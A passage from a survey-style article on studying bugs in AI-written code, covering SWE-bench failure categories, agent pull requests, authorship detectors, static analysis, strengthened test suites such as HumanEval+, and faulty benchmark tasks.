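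Errors in finding the code were much less common in the newer study, at 7%. Newer models are probably better at this, but the two studies also label errors differently. If a misleading suggestion in an issue sends a model to the wrong file, Liu and colleagues count this as an error in finding the code, while Jiang and colleagues count it as a misunderstanding of the problem.

Whether a patch changes the wrong place is partly a matter of judgement, because researchers usually decide by comparing it with the developers' patch. Agentless solved 13 issues that the developers had fixed by changing several files, and in 12 of them it changed only one file. Some of these smaller patches may be incomplete in ways the tests didn't detect, but others may be different solutions.

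### Agents that never submit a patch

Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify failed attempts on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, based on the last 20 steps of each log. The agents ran on the program SWE-agent, with limits of 50 steps and $2 per attempt. The shares below are calculated from the published counts for three of the six models.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
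| *Submitted a patch:* wrong solution | 37% | 11% | 11% |
| Syntax error | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong file | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Other | 10% | 6% | 29% |
| *Submitted nothing:* misused tools | 18% | 70% | 5% |
| Ran out of room for text | 7% | 2% | 32% |
| Stuck in a loop | 1% | 1% | 19% |

These figures are less reliable than those from the two manual studies. The percentages in the paper's text differ from the ones in its table, and the table lists 789 failures for GPT-4o, although the public set has only 731 tasks.

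In 73% of its failures on Pro, GPT-5 never submitted a patch. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, which also included GPT-5, all 900 attempts ended with the model deciding to submit. Pro's tasks are harder, but Jiang and colleagues also used different agent software and allowed up to 250 steps and $5 per attempt. A high rate of unfinished attempts may therefore reflect a study's limits and agent software as much as the model.

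### Why the categories differ from those for functions

The condition Claude wrote in the Astropy task could fit several labels. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme for HumanEval, it would be an incorrect condition. Tambon and colleagues, who studied functions from CoderEval, might have called it a missing corner case. Jiang and colleagues call it a side effect because it damaged another part of the project. The function-level labels describe what is wrong with the code, while the repository labels often describe what the patch did to the project or where the agent's work went wrong.

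Some failures in repository tasks have no equivalent in tasks that ask for a single function. When an agent submits nothing, there is no generated code to contain a bug, and the project still has its original bug, which a person probably wrote. In the Django task, the lines that the models added may all have been correct, and the fault was in a file they left unchanged.

Some bugs common in function-level studies should also be rarer in patches, because an agent can run its code and fix a crash or a missing import before it submits. Agents do not always do this, as the syntax errors in Claude Opus 4.1's patches show.

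The studies also count different things. Wang and colleagues count individual errors, while Jiang and colleagues give each failed attempt one label. Liu and colleagues report the percentage of failed issues with at least one error of each kind, so their percentages can add up to more than 100%. Comparing the percentages across studies therefore can't show whether, for example, logic errors are more common in functions than in repositories.

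### What the selection leaves out

SWE-bench includes a change only if it resolved an issue, added or changed tests, and was accepted. This excludes code without tests and changes that developers discussed outside the issue tracker or never finished. The popular open-source libraries it draws on may also differ from a company's internal software. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the tasks from start-ups' private code and 41.8% of the public tasks.

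The original SWE-bench has few issues that involve new features or user interfaces, and only 2% of its issues contain an image. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists separate benchmarks for these gaps, including FEA-Bench for new features and SWE-bench Multimodal for issues with visual information. SWE-Bench Pro covers both kinds of task.

Visual bugs are also hard for the agents themselves to check. Liu and colleagues found that an agent working on the plotting library Matplotlib might confirm that its code produced an image without checking whether the image was correct.

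Tests rarely measure design quality. In one task on the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-5 copied more than 100 lines from another library into the project. The developers had instead added a small function that intercepted an existing call. If a patch like GPT-5's passed the tests, SWE-bench would count it as correct, even though the copied code would not receive later updates to the original.

Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel, grades the design of code as well as its behaviour. In July 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks when design did not count and 15.9% when it did. Claude Fable 5's score fell less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, which put it ahead of GPT-5.5. A study based only on tests would miss most of the problems behind these drops.

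### Scores in 2026

The best score on Verified rose from 80.9% in February 2026 to 95.0% in June, according to Digital Applied (2026). A model that scores 95.0% fails only 25 tasks, which leaves few failures to classify, as with HumanEval.

Published scores on Pro vary with the set-up. Morph, a software vendor, lists a top score of 61.5% in November 2026 among models that Scale AI ran with identical agent software. The top score in a separate list of developers' own results is 89.9%. The two scores belong to different models, so the set-up does not explain the whole gap.

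| Benchmark | Date | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 95.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, identical software | November 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, 61.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, developers' results | November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 89.9% |
| DeepSWE | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, 70% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, including design | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 29.1% |
| Real-SWE | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 38.8% |
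| ExpertCrowd-SWE | November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3% |

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February because of faulty tests and leaked solutions, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that nobody should publish a ranking without evidence that the tasks have been checked. No single benchmark seems to have replaced Verified and Pro.

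The newer benchmarks differ too much for their scores to be comparable. DeepSWE gives the model a brief prompt, and its solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines as those in Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. One DeepSWE task is to add a step size to list slicing in a small programming language. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private company code for work such as billing and tax calculations, but has only ten tasks.

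*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) may be more useful for studying bugs because its graders give partial credit. They score each patch on several criteria, some of them mandatory, so a researcher could see which parts of a change went wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.3%, but this includes partial credit and is not the share of tasks it fully solved. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose tasks that are difficult for current models, so they provide many failures to study but are not a typical sample of programming work.

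## Conversations, pull requests and coursework

Unlike benchmark tasks, code that a model wrote for a user usually comes without tests. Often there is also no record of what the user asked for, and sometimes researchers must first work out whether a model wrote the code.

### Conversations with ChatGPT

In May 2023, OpenAI began letting users share ChatGPT conversations through public links. *DevGPT* (Xiao, Treude and colleagues, 2023) collected these links from GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News nine times between July and October. Its 12 October snapshot has 4,733 links to 3,794 different conversations. It contains 19,106 pieces of code, a total that includes a conversation's code once for each kind of place that links to it. Nearly three-quarters of the code comes from conversations that developers linked in source files.

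The shared page shows both the prompts and ChatGPT's answers, so there is little doubt about who wrote the code. DevGPT also records where each link appeared, so researchers can compare an answer with the code in a related commit (a saved change to a project). *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025) describes DevChat, a similar collection built by searching GitHub for the web address that all shared ChatGPT links have in common.

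### Pull requests and labelled commits

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. Most of the studies below use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"). This subset also includes reviews, comments and the code changes. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of its pull requests.

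AIDev identifies agents by their GitHub accounts, by labels that the agents' platforms add, and by information stored with each commit, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Copilot and Devin have their own accounts. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them. That developer may therefore have edited the code before opening the pull request.

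Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used similar signs, including the "Co-authored-by" line that some tools add to commit messages, to find individual commits involving an AI assistant. They analysed 302,579 commits from 6,299 projects. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed the assistant's involvement in all 99 commits they could still access. But they relied on the same information as the automatic rules, so the check does not prove that the assistant wrote every line.

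### Guessing who wrote the code

Gao and colleagues note that many developers may not say which parts of their code a tool generated. Some researchers therefore use detectors, which look for statistical traces of a language model. One detector, DetectCodeGPT, inserts spaces and line breaks into code and measures how much less predictable the code becomes to a language model. The drop in predictability tends to be larger for code that a model wrote.

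*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied DetectCodeGPT to eight open-source projects, four run by companies and four by communities. It examined the code as it stood each October from 2021 to 2025. In Go-github, a Google project, the detector flagged 82% of the code as AI-generated in 2021, the year Copilot appeared, and 70% in 2025. The share fell in four of the eight projects.

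AI use almost certainly did not fall over these years, and Ji and colleagues say the early figures are not evidence of actual use. They suggest the detector wrongly flags repetitive human code as AI-generated. Tests made up 62% of the flagged code they sampled from Go-github, and the flagged tests often contained repeated structures and fixed blocks of data. When the researchers lowered the detector's threshold by 20%, it flagged more than 90% of the code in every project.

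Detectors of model-written comments were unreliable too. Ji and colleagues set the thresholds of eight detectors using comments of known origin. The detector with the best overall score flagged 71 of 225 human comments as model-written and missed 149 of 702 model-written comments.

The researchers then ran DetectCodeGPT on files with known bugs from 2021 onwards. It flagged 10.79% of the bugs from the National Vulnerability Database, a US catalogue of security flaws, and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds programs unusual inputs to find crashes. Ji and colleagues suggest that developers may have removed bugs from AI-written code before committing it.

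The percentages are weak evidence for this. The detector judged whole files, so a person may have written the faulty lines in a file that contains AI code. Given the results for 2021, people may also have written many of the flagged files without AI. A low share of bugs would also mean little if AI had written an equally low share of all the code in those projects.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also infers authorship, and describes its code only as "likely" AI-generated.

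### Stack Overflow questions and student assignments

Some researchers ask a model real questions from Stack Overflow. They know the model wrote the answer, but nobody has used it in a project. Many questions come without a complete program or input data, so the researchers may have to judge the answer by reading it or comparing it with a human answer from the site.

Studies can use coursework in two ways. Researchers can give a course's assignments to a model, which works much like a small benchmark because they know the model wrote the code and may be able to check it with the teacher's tests. They can also collect students' submissions, but these may mix the student's code with the model's. To tell the two apart, researchers depend on editing records or on what students disclose, and students have a reason to hide AI use where the course forbids it.

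### What static analysis finds

To apply static analysis to a change, researchers run a checking tool on the code before and after it and count the new warnings.

Liu and colleagues found 484,366 new issues this way. About 89% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or maintain, 6% were correctness issues and 5% were security issues. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used a different tool on 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents in AIDev had written for Python projects. It counted 1,190 new issues, of which 89% were code smells, 4% were bugs and 7% were code that needed a security review.

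These similar results probably reflect the tools as much as the code. A tool can easily detect an unused variable or repeated text, but it usually cannot detect that a function calculates the wrong total. The tools therefore miss most functional bugs, which dominate the failures on HumanEval.

Static analysis does find some problems that tests tend to miss. The most common issue in the study by Liu and colleagues was error handling that catches every kind of error. Claude Code added this example to ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages:

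```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is damaged, the program continues without the data and reports nothing. A test with a valid file would pass.

Of the correctness issues, 82% were undefined names. In one function, Devin wrote a call that passed an undefined variable, `cache`. The call would crash with a NameError whenever it ran, but the bug stayed in the project for 42 days. A benchmark test that called the function would have exposed it.

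A small share of changes can account for many of the issues in these counts. All the correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, one pull request by Cursor had 233 of the 1,190 issues.

### Later fixes and reviewers' comments

Later fixes can reveal functional bugs that no checking rule describes. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. When a later commit modified or deleted a line, they classified the purpose of that commit from its message and the files it changed.

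Developers changed agents' lines about as often as human lines overall, but they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. The difference in bugs may not be 46%, because a fix can also change correct lines, and bugs that nobody notices are not counted. Developers may also give agents different work from what they do themselves.

Reviewers' comments also address functional problems more than static analysis does. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) examined 12,191 comments on accepted pull requests and 2,558 on rejected ones. Features and functional correctness were the most common theme in both groups. But *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that only 39.7% of the pull requests in AIDev's subset received a review or comment from an account other than the author's.

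### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, tested whether a rejected pull request is equivalent to a failed benchmark task. They examined 600 rejected requests from AIDev, 562 of which were still accessible, and assigned each a main reason for rejection.

| Main reason | Requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 41% |
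| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed build or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Unwanted or unsuitable change | 46 | 8% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Ignored instructions or licence problems | 13 | 2% |

Only the 99 failed builds or tests and the 34 cases of incorrect or incomplete code point directly to a fault in the code. Many of the other requests may also contain bugs, but nobody had a reason to look for them.

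Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, reached a similar conclusion from 353 rejected requests. They found clear evidence of agent failure in 36%, blamed the project's workflow in 31%, and could not determine the reason in 33%. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), the share without a clear reason was 67.9%. Peralta and colleagues meant to exclude requests without human comments, which should have lowered their share of unexplained rejections. The filter seems to have missed some, because they also report rejected requests with no comments.

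Sometimes the agent did not deliver a fix. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to the companies that provide the agents. In one case, Copilot had reached its limit on requests to the model.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of an agent's work, because the merged code can be partly the reviewers' work. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers had asked for revisions or added their own commits in 56 of them (15%). These changes mostly dealt with missing tests, the set-up of automatic checks and the project's conventions.

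### Human and AI versions of the same function

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, avoided the authorship problem by generating the AI code themselves or taking it from a dataset built the same way. They started with 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects. Three models each wrote a new version of each function from its description, and two of the models also saw the function's first line. The researchers then checked every version with Pylint for Python or PMD for Java, leaving out rules about formatting and documentation.

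| Functions with at least one warning | Human | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |

Neither people nor models did better overall, but their typical warnings differed. In Python, 37% of Qwen's warnings were for arguments the function never used, while 47% of the warnings for human-written functions were for using a name that starts with an underscore, which by convention is private to a class.

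The method may have produced some of these warnings about human-written code. Code inside a class may use that class's private names, but the researchers analysed each function on its own, so Pylint could not always detect that a function belonged to the class. Cotroneo and colleagues add that developers often use private names outside their class on purpose.

The study calls all these warnings "defects", but it didn't run the code. An unused argument may mean that the model ignored part of the task, or it may be harmless. A neatly written function that returns the wrong result would produce no warning. The study therefore shows differences in coding habits more clearly than differences in functional bugs.

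Security warnings were more common in the models' code. They affected 3% of the human Java functions and 6 to 20% of the models' versions. The gap was much smaller in Python, at 5.6% for human code and 5.7 to 8.0% for the models' code.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the comparison to C and to 787,562 functions. In C, the human code had more of the severe memory-safety warnings. However, the models' functions were only about half as long as the human ones, which leaves fewer places for a warning. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 produced defects on about two-thirds of 600 tasks, but the researchers had drawn the tasks from the functions most prone to defects.

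### How realistic recorded code is

Recorded code comes from work that somebody wanted done, which makes it more realistic than benchmark code in one important way. AIDev includes documentation, build settings and other changes that SWE-bench leaves out unless they come with suitable tests. But realistic tasks don't guarantee that the recorded answers are a fair sample of what models write.

Datasets of conversations and datasets of commits can give different bug rates for the same work. Suppose a developer asks ChatGPT for five functions, discards one, repairs two of the others and commits all four. If the developer shares the conversation, DevGPT contains all five original answers, while a dataset of commits contains four functions, two of them already repaired. Such repairs seem to be common. Cotroneo and colleagues cite an analysis of developers' ChatGPT conversations which found that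 developers often changed the code considerably before using it.

Nobody knows how shared conversations differ from unshared ones. People may share an answer because it helped them or because it was wrong, so the bug rate in shared conversations could be higher or lower than in unshared ones.

Pull requests go through a similar selection. Ehsani and colleagues found that in AIDev's subset, projects merged 83% of Codex's requests and 43% of Copilot's. Copilot opens a request itself after a maintainer assigns it an issue, whereas a developer who runs Codex can check the code and drop a bad attempt before opening a request. The gap may partly reflect this earlier check rather than better code.

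The original request is often missing as well. AIDev's subset has 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most 15% of its pull requests have a linked issue. The others still have a description, but the agent may have written it. If the agent misunderstood the developer, its description may match the code even though both are wrong. Tambon and colleagues found that misinterpretation was the most common bug pattern in CoderEval answers. Researchers who have only the code and the agent's description would probably miss many bugs of this kind.

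## Bugs that weak tests miss

A test exposes a bug only if its input makes the faulty code fail. MBPP and HumanEval have only a few tests per task, so many faulty answers pass. A study that examines only answers that fail the tests will miss these bugs, and will miss some kinds much more often than others.

### A crash on an empty list

Dou and colleagues give the example of a function that should rotate a list to the right, moving the last n items to the front. They print the function only up to the line with the bug, and the last line below is a likely completion.

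```python
def rotate_right(lst, n):
    length = len(lst)
    rotation_count = n % length
    return lst[-rotation_count:] + lst[:-rotation_count]
```

The third line handles rotations longer than the list. Rotating four items by five places has the same effect as rotating them by one, so for the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and n = 5 the function calculates 5 % 4 = 1 and correctly returns `[4, 1, 2, 3]`. But an empty list has length 0, so the function tries to divide by zero and Python raises a ZeroDivisionError.

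If a function crashes only when given an empty list, it will pass any number of tests that use non-empty lists, but a single test with an empty list would expose the bug. Dou and colleagues class this as a runtime bug because the program crashes. They class code that runs but gives a wrong result in special cases separately, as a type of functional bug, so missed edge cases can appear in two places in their results.

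### How EvalPlus adds tests

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, a program that generates more tests for an existing benchmark. They used it to build HumanEval+, which has the same 164 tasks as HumanEval.

First, ChatGPT writes about 30 "seed" inputs for each task. Its prompt contains the reference solution, some of the existing test inputs and an instruction to write interesting new ones. A language model is useful because some tasks accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which older input generators struggle to produce.

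Getting hundreds of inputs from ChatGPT would be slow and expensive, so EvalPlus creates the rest by type-aware mutation, which means making small random changes that suit each value's type. It raises or lowers a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats or alters items in a list. Each valid new input joins the pool and can be mutated again. For the rotation function, removing the only item from the list in the input `([7], 2)` gives `([], 2)`, which exposes the crash. The researchers generated 1,000 inputs per task this way, with a one-hour time limit.

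EvalPlus then runs the model's answer and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs, so nobody has to write the expected outputs by hand. This works only if the reference solution is right. Liu, Xia and colleagues found mistakes in more than 10% of HumanEval's reference solutions and rewrote all 164.

The researchers also had to exclude inputs that a task doesn't cover. If a task concerns only positive numbers, a crash on −3 is not a bug. They wrote explicit conditions, such as `n > 0`, for 83 of the tasks, and EvalPlus discards any input that breaks them. Similarly, the rotation function's crash on an empty list would not count if its task ruled out empty lists.

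The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (The first figure is higher than the usual 7.7, probably because it counts more than 100 random checks in each of four tasks.)

MBPP+ followed, with about 35 times as many tests as MBPP, according to EvalPlus. It uses only tasks that people had checked by hand. In April 2024, its developers removed some broken tasks, reducing the total from 399 to 378.

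### How much scores fall

The table shows 2023 results for five of the 26 models that Liu, Xia and colleagues tested, with one answer per task. The failure counts are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Model | Pass rate, HumanEval | Pass rate, HumanEval+ | Failures, HumanEval | Failures, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 19 | 39 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 44 | 60 |
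| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 47 | 54 |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 108 | 116 |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 110 | 120 |

With stronger tests, GPT-4's failures doubled, while CodeGen's rose by 9%. Weak tests therefore distort a bug study most when the model is strong, because they miss a larger share of its bugs.

Reading the code is not a reliable substitute for more tests. In their study of HumanEval errors, Wang, Zhou and colleagues read code from six models and found 19 wrong answers that had passed the tests. The added tests revealed 20 wrong answers from GPT-4 alone.

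More recent figures suggest that the gap persists, at least for small models. In tests reported in *dQwen3.5* (2026), Dream-Coder-7B scored 65.9% on HumanEval and 57.9% on HumanEval+, while CoDA scored 25.0% and 20.1%. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 89.6% on HumanEval+, so its gap could be at most 10.4 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for GPT-4 in 2023.

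The same paper shows the risk of taking the two scores from different studies. GPT-4.1's score ranged from 84.8% to 90.9% depending on instructions about the answer's format, the model's role and the urgency of the task. To measure the effect of the tests alone, researchers need to run both test suites on the same answers.

In late-2023 results from EvalPlus, GPT-4-Turbo scored 83.5% on MBPP and 70.7% on MBPP+. These results predate the removal of the broken tasks, which EvalPlus expected to raise scores by about 4 points, so some of the MBPP+ failures were probably due to broken tasks rather than bugs in the generated code.

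HumanEval+ is still in use. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on it. The best model passed 78.0% of the tasks and failed the other 36.

### Which bugs the added tests reveal

Most of the bugs that only HumanEval+ exposes probably involve edge cases. If a bug affects ordinary inputs, one of the original tests will usually catch it. The remaining bugs affect inputs that the original tests lack, such as empty lists, negative numbers or repeated values, and EvalPlus is good at producing these. Liu, Xia and colleagues list checking whether a negative number is prime among the cases that were hardest for models.

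Ordinary inputs can also hide a bug by luck. One HumanEval task asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer, simplified here, sorts the elements and then puts them into a set, which does not preserve their order:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    elements = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(elements))
```

The function passed all of HumanEval's tests because sets of small integers often come out in ascending order in Python, due to how it stores them. HumanEval+ catches the mistake with a test where both lists are `[6, 8, 1]` and the function returns `[8, 1, 6]`. The error is in the function's main logic, not in its handling of a special case.

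Edge cases are overrepresented among the newly exposed bugs, so they will make up a larger share of the bugs found with HumanEval+ than of those found in the same answers with HumanEval. For example, if edge cases explained 5 of GPT-4's 19 failures on HumanEval and 15 of the 20 that only HumanEval+ exposes, their share of all failures would rise from 26% to 51%. Dou and colleagues used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, so their counts of missed edge cases are not directly comparable with counts from the original benchmarks.

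### What coverage measures

Developers usually have no reference solution to compare their code with, so they judge a test suite by other criteria. Three are common:

- **Statement coverage** is the share of a program's statements that the tests run.
- **Branch coverage** is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. Full branch coverage requires every `if` condition to be true in at least one test and false in at least one.
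- **Mutation testing** creates many copies of a program, each with a small artificial fault, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The score is the share of these "mutants" that behave differently from the original in at least one test.

The rotation function shows a limit of statement and branch coverage. One test with a non-empty list runs every statement, and the function has no `if` conditions, so both measures reach 100%. The bug is a missing check for empty lists, and coverage cannot measure code that the model did not write. Measuring coverage on the reference solution may help. If the reference handles empty lists in a separate branch, full branch coverage requires a test with an empty list.

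Liu, Xia and colleagues compared criteria for selecting tests when they built a smaller version of HumanEval+. They kept the original tests and added only as many new ones as each criterion required.

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to match HumanEval+ in branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to expose the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
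| Enough to reject other models' wrong answers | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three criteria combined | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Of the 20 wrong answers that the full HumanEval+ caught, the tests chosen for branch coverage caught only 4, while those chosen to reject other models' wrong answers caught 16. About 14 tests chosen the second way did nearly as well as 764 because different models often fail on the same inputs.

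### Test criteria on newer models' code

The September 2026 study by Hamidi and colleagues tested the three criteria on code written by newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study's hard-to-detect faults come from HumanEval+, MBPP, BigCodeBench and NaturalCodeBench, a benchmark meant to resemble real coding requests.

For each fault, the researchers picked machine-written tests at random and kept those that raised the chosen measure, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool of tests. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of fault and measure. The table shows the share of faults that the suites triggered, averaged over the five models, including faults that the suites triggered but did not detect.

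| Benchmark | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| MBPP | 34% | 50% | 27% |
| BigCodeBench | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 42% | 44% | 39% |
| Average | 33% | 39% | 32% |

All three criteria missed most of the faults. Hamidi and colleagues write that mutation testing did marginally better than coverage, but by these averages branch coverage triggered more faults. They also found that choosing tests by any of the criteria was little better than choosing them at random.

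The suites detected far fewer faults than they triggered, because the models had often written the wrong expected output. The detection rate was at most 11% for any combination of model, benchmark and criterion. These low rates matter most to developers who let a model write both the code and the tests. The triggering rates are more relevant to bug studies. A benchmark's expected outputs should agree with a correct reference solution, so a test that triggers a fault normally detects it too.

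When models rewrote the expected outputs from the task description alone, the test suites chosen by mutation testing detected 28.6% of GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, up from 1%. Detection by the suites chosen by coverage did not change for any model or benchmark. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the test inputs, which stayed the same. But the mutation suites also kept their inputs, and correct outputs should help any suite that triggers faults. The lack of change may come from how the researchers ran the comparison.

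### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, so the tests may miss mistakes that a different fix would introduce.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches, written by three systems, that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran every test file in each project, 7.8% of the patches failed.

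They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the developers' patch and fail with the generated one, or the reverse. This revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour can still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issues were too vague about what the code should do. From these results, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

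Half of the 22 incorrect patches solved the issue but broke something else. In the mathematics library SymPy, for example, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off caused a false error about imaginary coordinates. The generated patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also made SymPy accept points that really had imaginary coordinates. Another six patches solved only part of the problem.

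In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a model to write additional tests. One task required the plotting library seaborn to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covered only data with values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed, so it failed when only x had a missing value.

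In total, they found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench Lite and Verified had recorded as correct. Some were missed because of weak tests, and others because SWE-bench's software, which reads the results from a log, sometimes misread test names that took up more than one line.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

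| Study | How it checked the patches | Passing patches checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | All existing tests of the project | 877 | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Existing and new tests, with manual review of a sample | 877 | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | New tests, only for 26 Verified tasks known to have weak tests | 584 | 15.7% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | New tests aimed at plausible mistakes | 11,041 | 19.8% |

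The share of patches rejected depends heavily on the tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on their 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only about 1%.

The 19.8% may include some correct patches. The new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks initially required details specific to the developers' patch, and the researchers corrected them. Excluding these 53 tasks lowers the rate to 15.2%. Some other rejections are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a numeric password to text. The issue was about changing how Django passes the password to a PostgreSQL program, and other reviewers might have classed these patches as undecided.

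Yu, Cao and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed special ones. Stricter tests on repository tasks therefore catch many bugs besides missed edge cases.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the new tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved.

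Studies of failed patches miss all these bugs. Jiang and colleagues, for example, did not classify the 657 attempts on SWE-bench Verified that passed. If 11 to 20% of those were wrong, the study missed roughly 70 to 130 faulty patches. Many of them would probably be partial fixes or patches that broke other parts of the project, so the share of these problems could be higher than the study reports.

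## Correct code marked wrong by faulty tasks

Faulty tasks cause correct code to fail, and a researcher who trusts the benchmark then records a bug that does not exist. The fault can lie in an expected output, in the reference solution, or in a prompt that leaves out something the tests check.

### A tuple of integers

One MBPP task is to convert "a given tuple of positive integers into a single integer". (A tuple is a fixed sequence of values in Python.) Dou and colleagues print it with one example, in which (1, 2, 3) becomes 123, and compare a model's answer with the reference solution:

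```python
# Model's answer (some names changed)
def to_int(numbers):
    total = 0
    for digit in numbers:
        total = 10 * total + digit
    return total

# Reference solution (some names changed)
def to_int(numbers):
    return int("".join(map(str, numbers)))
```

For (1, 2, 3), the model's code calculates 1, then 12, then 123. The reference solution converts each number to text, joins the text into "123" and converts that back to a number. The two functions return the same result as long as every number after the first has a single digit.

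| Input | Model's answer | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 123 | 123 |
| (12, 3) | 123 | 123 |
| (1, 23) | 33 | 123 |

Dou and colleagues tested the models on MBPP+, so at least one of the benchmark's tests for this task must contain a longer number after the first position. They classify the failure as a "misunderstanding and logic error" and explain that the model mistook joining numbers for adding them.

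The prompt is partly at fault because neither the description nor the example shows how to handle a number with more than one digit, such as 23. Both fit a tuple of single digits, and the variable name `digit` suggests that the model read them this way. But the description allows any positive integers, and 33 is hardly a sensible result for (1, 23). A careful programmer would probably have noticed the gap and joined the numbers, so "missing corner case" may be a fairer label than "misunderstanding". Researchers could test how much the prompt contributed by adding the example (1, 23) → 123 and asking the model again.

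Other failures are more clearly bugs in the model's code. In another MBPP task, a function with the strange name `is_Diff` must check whether a number is divisible by 11. One model's answer instead checks whether the sum of the digits is odd. The name may have contributed to the error, but the task description is clear.

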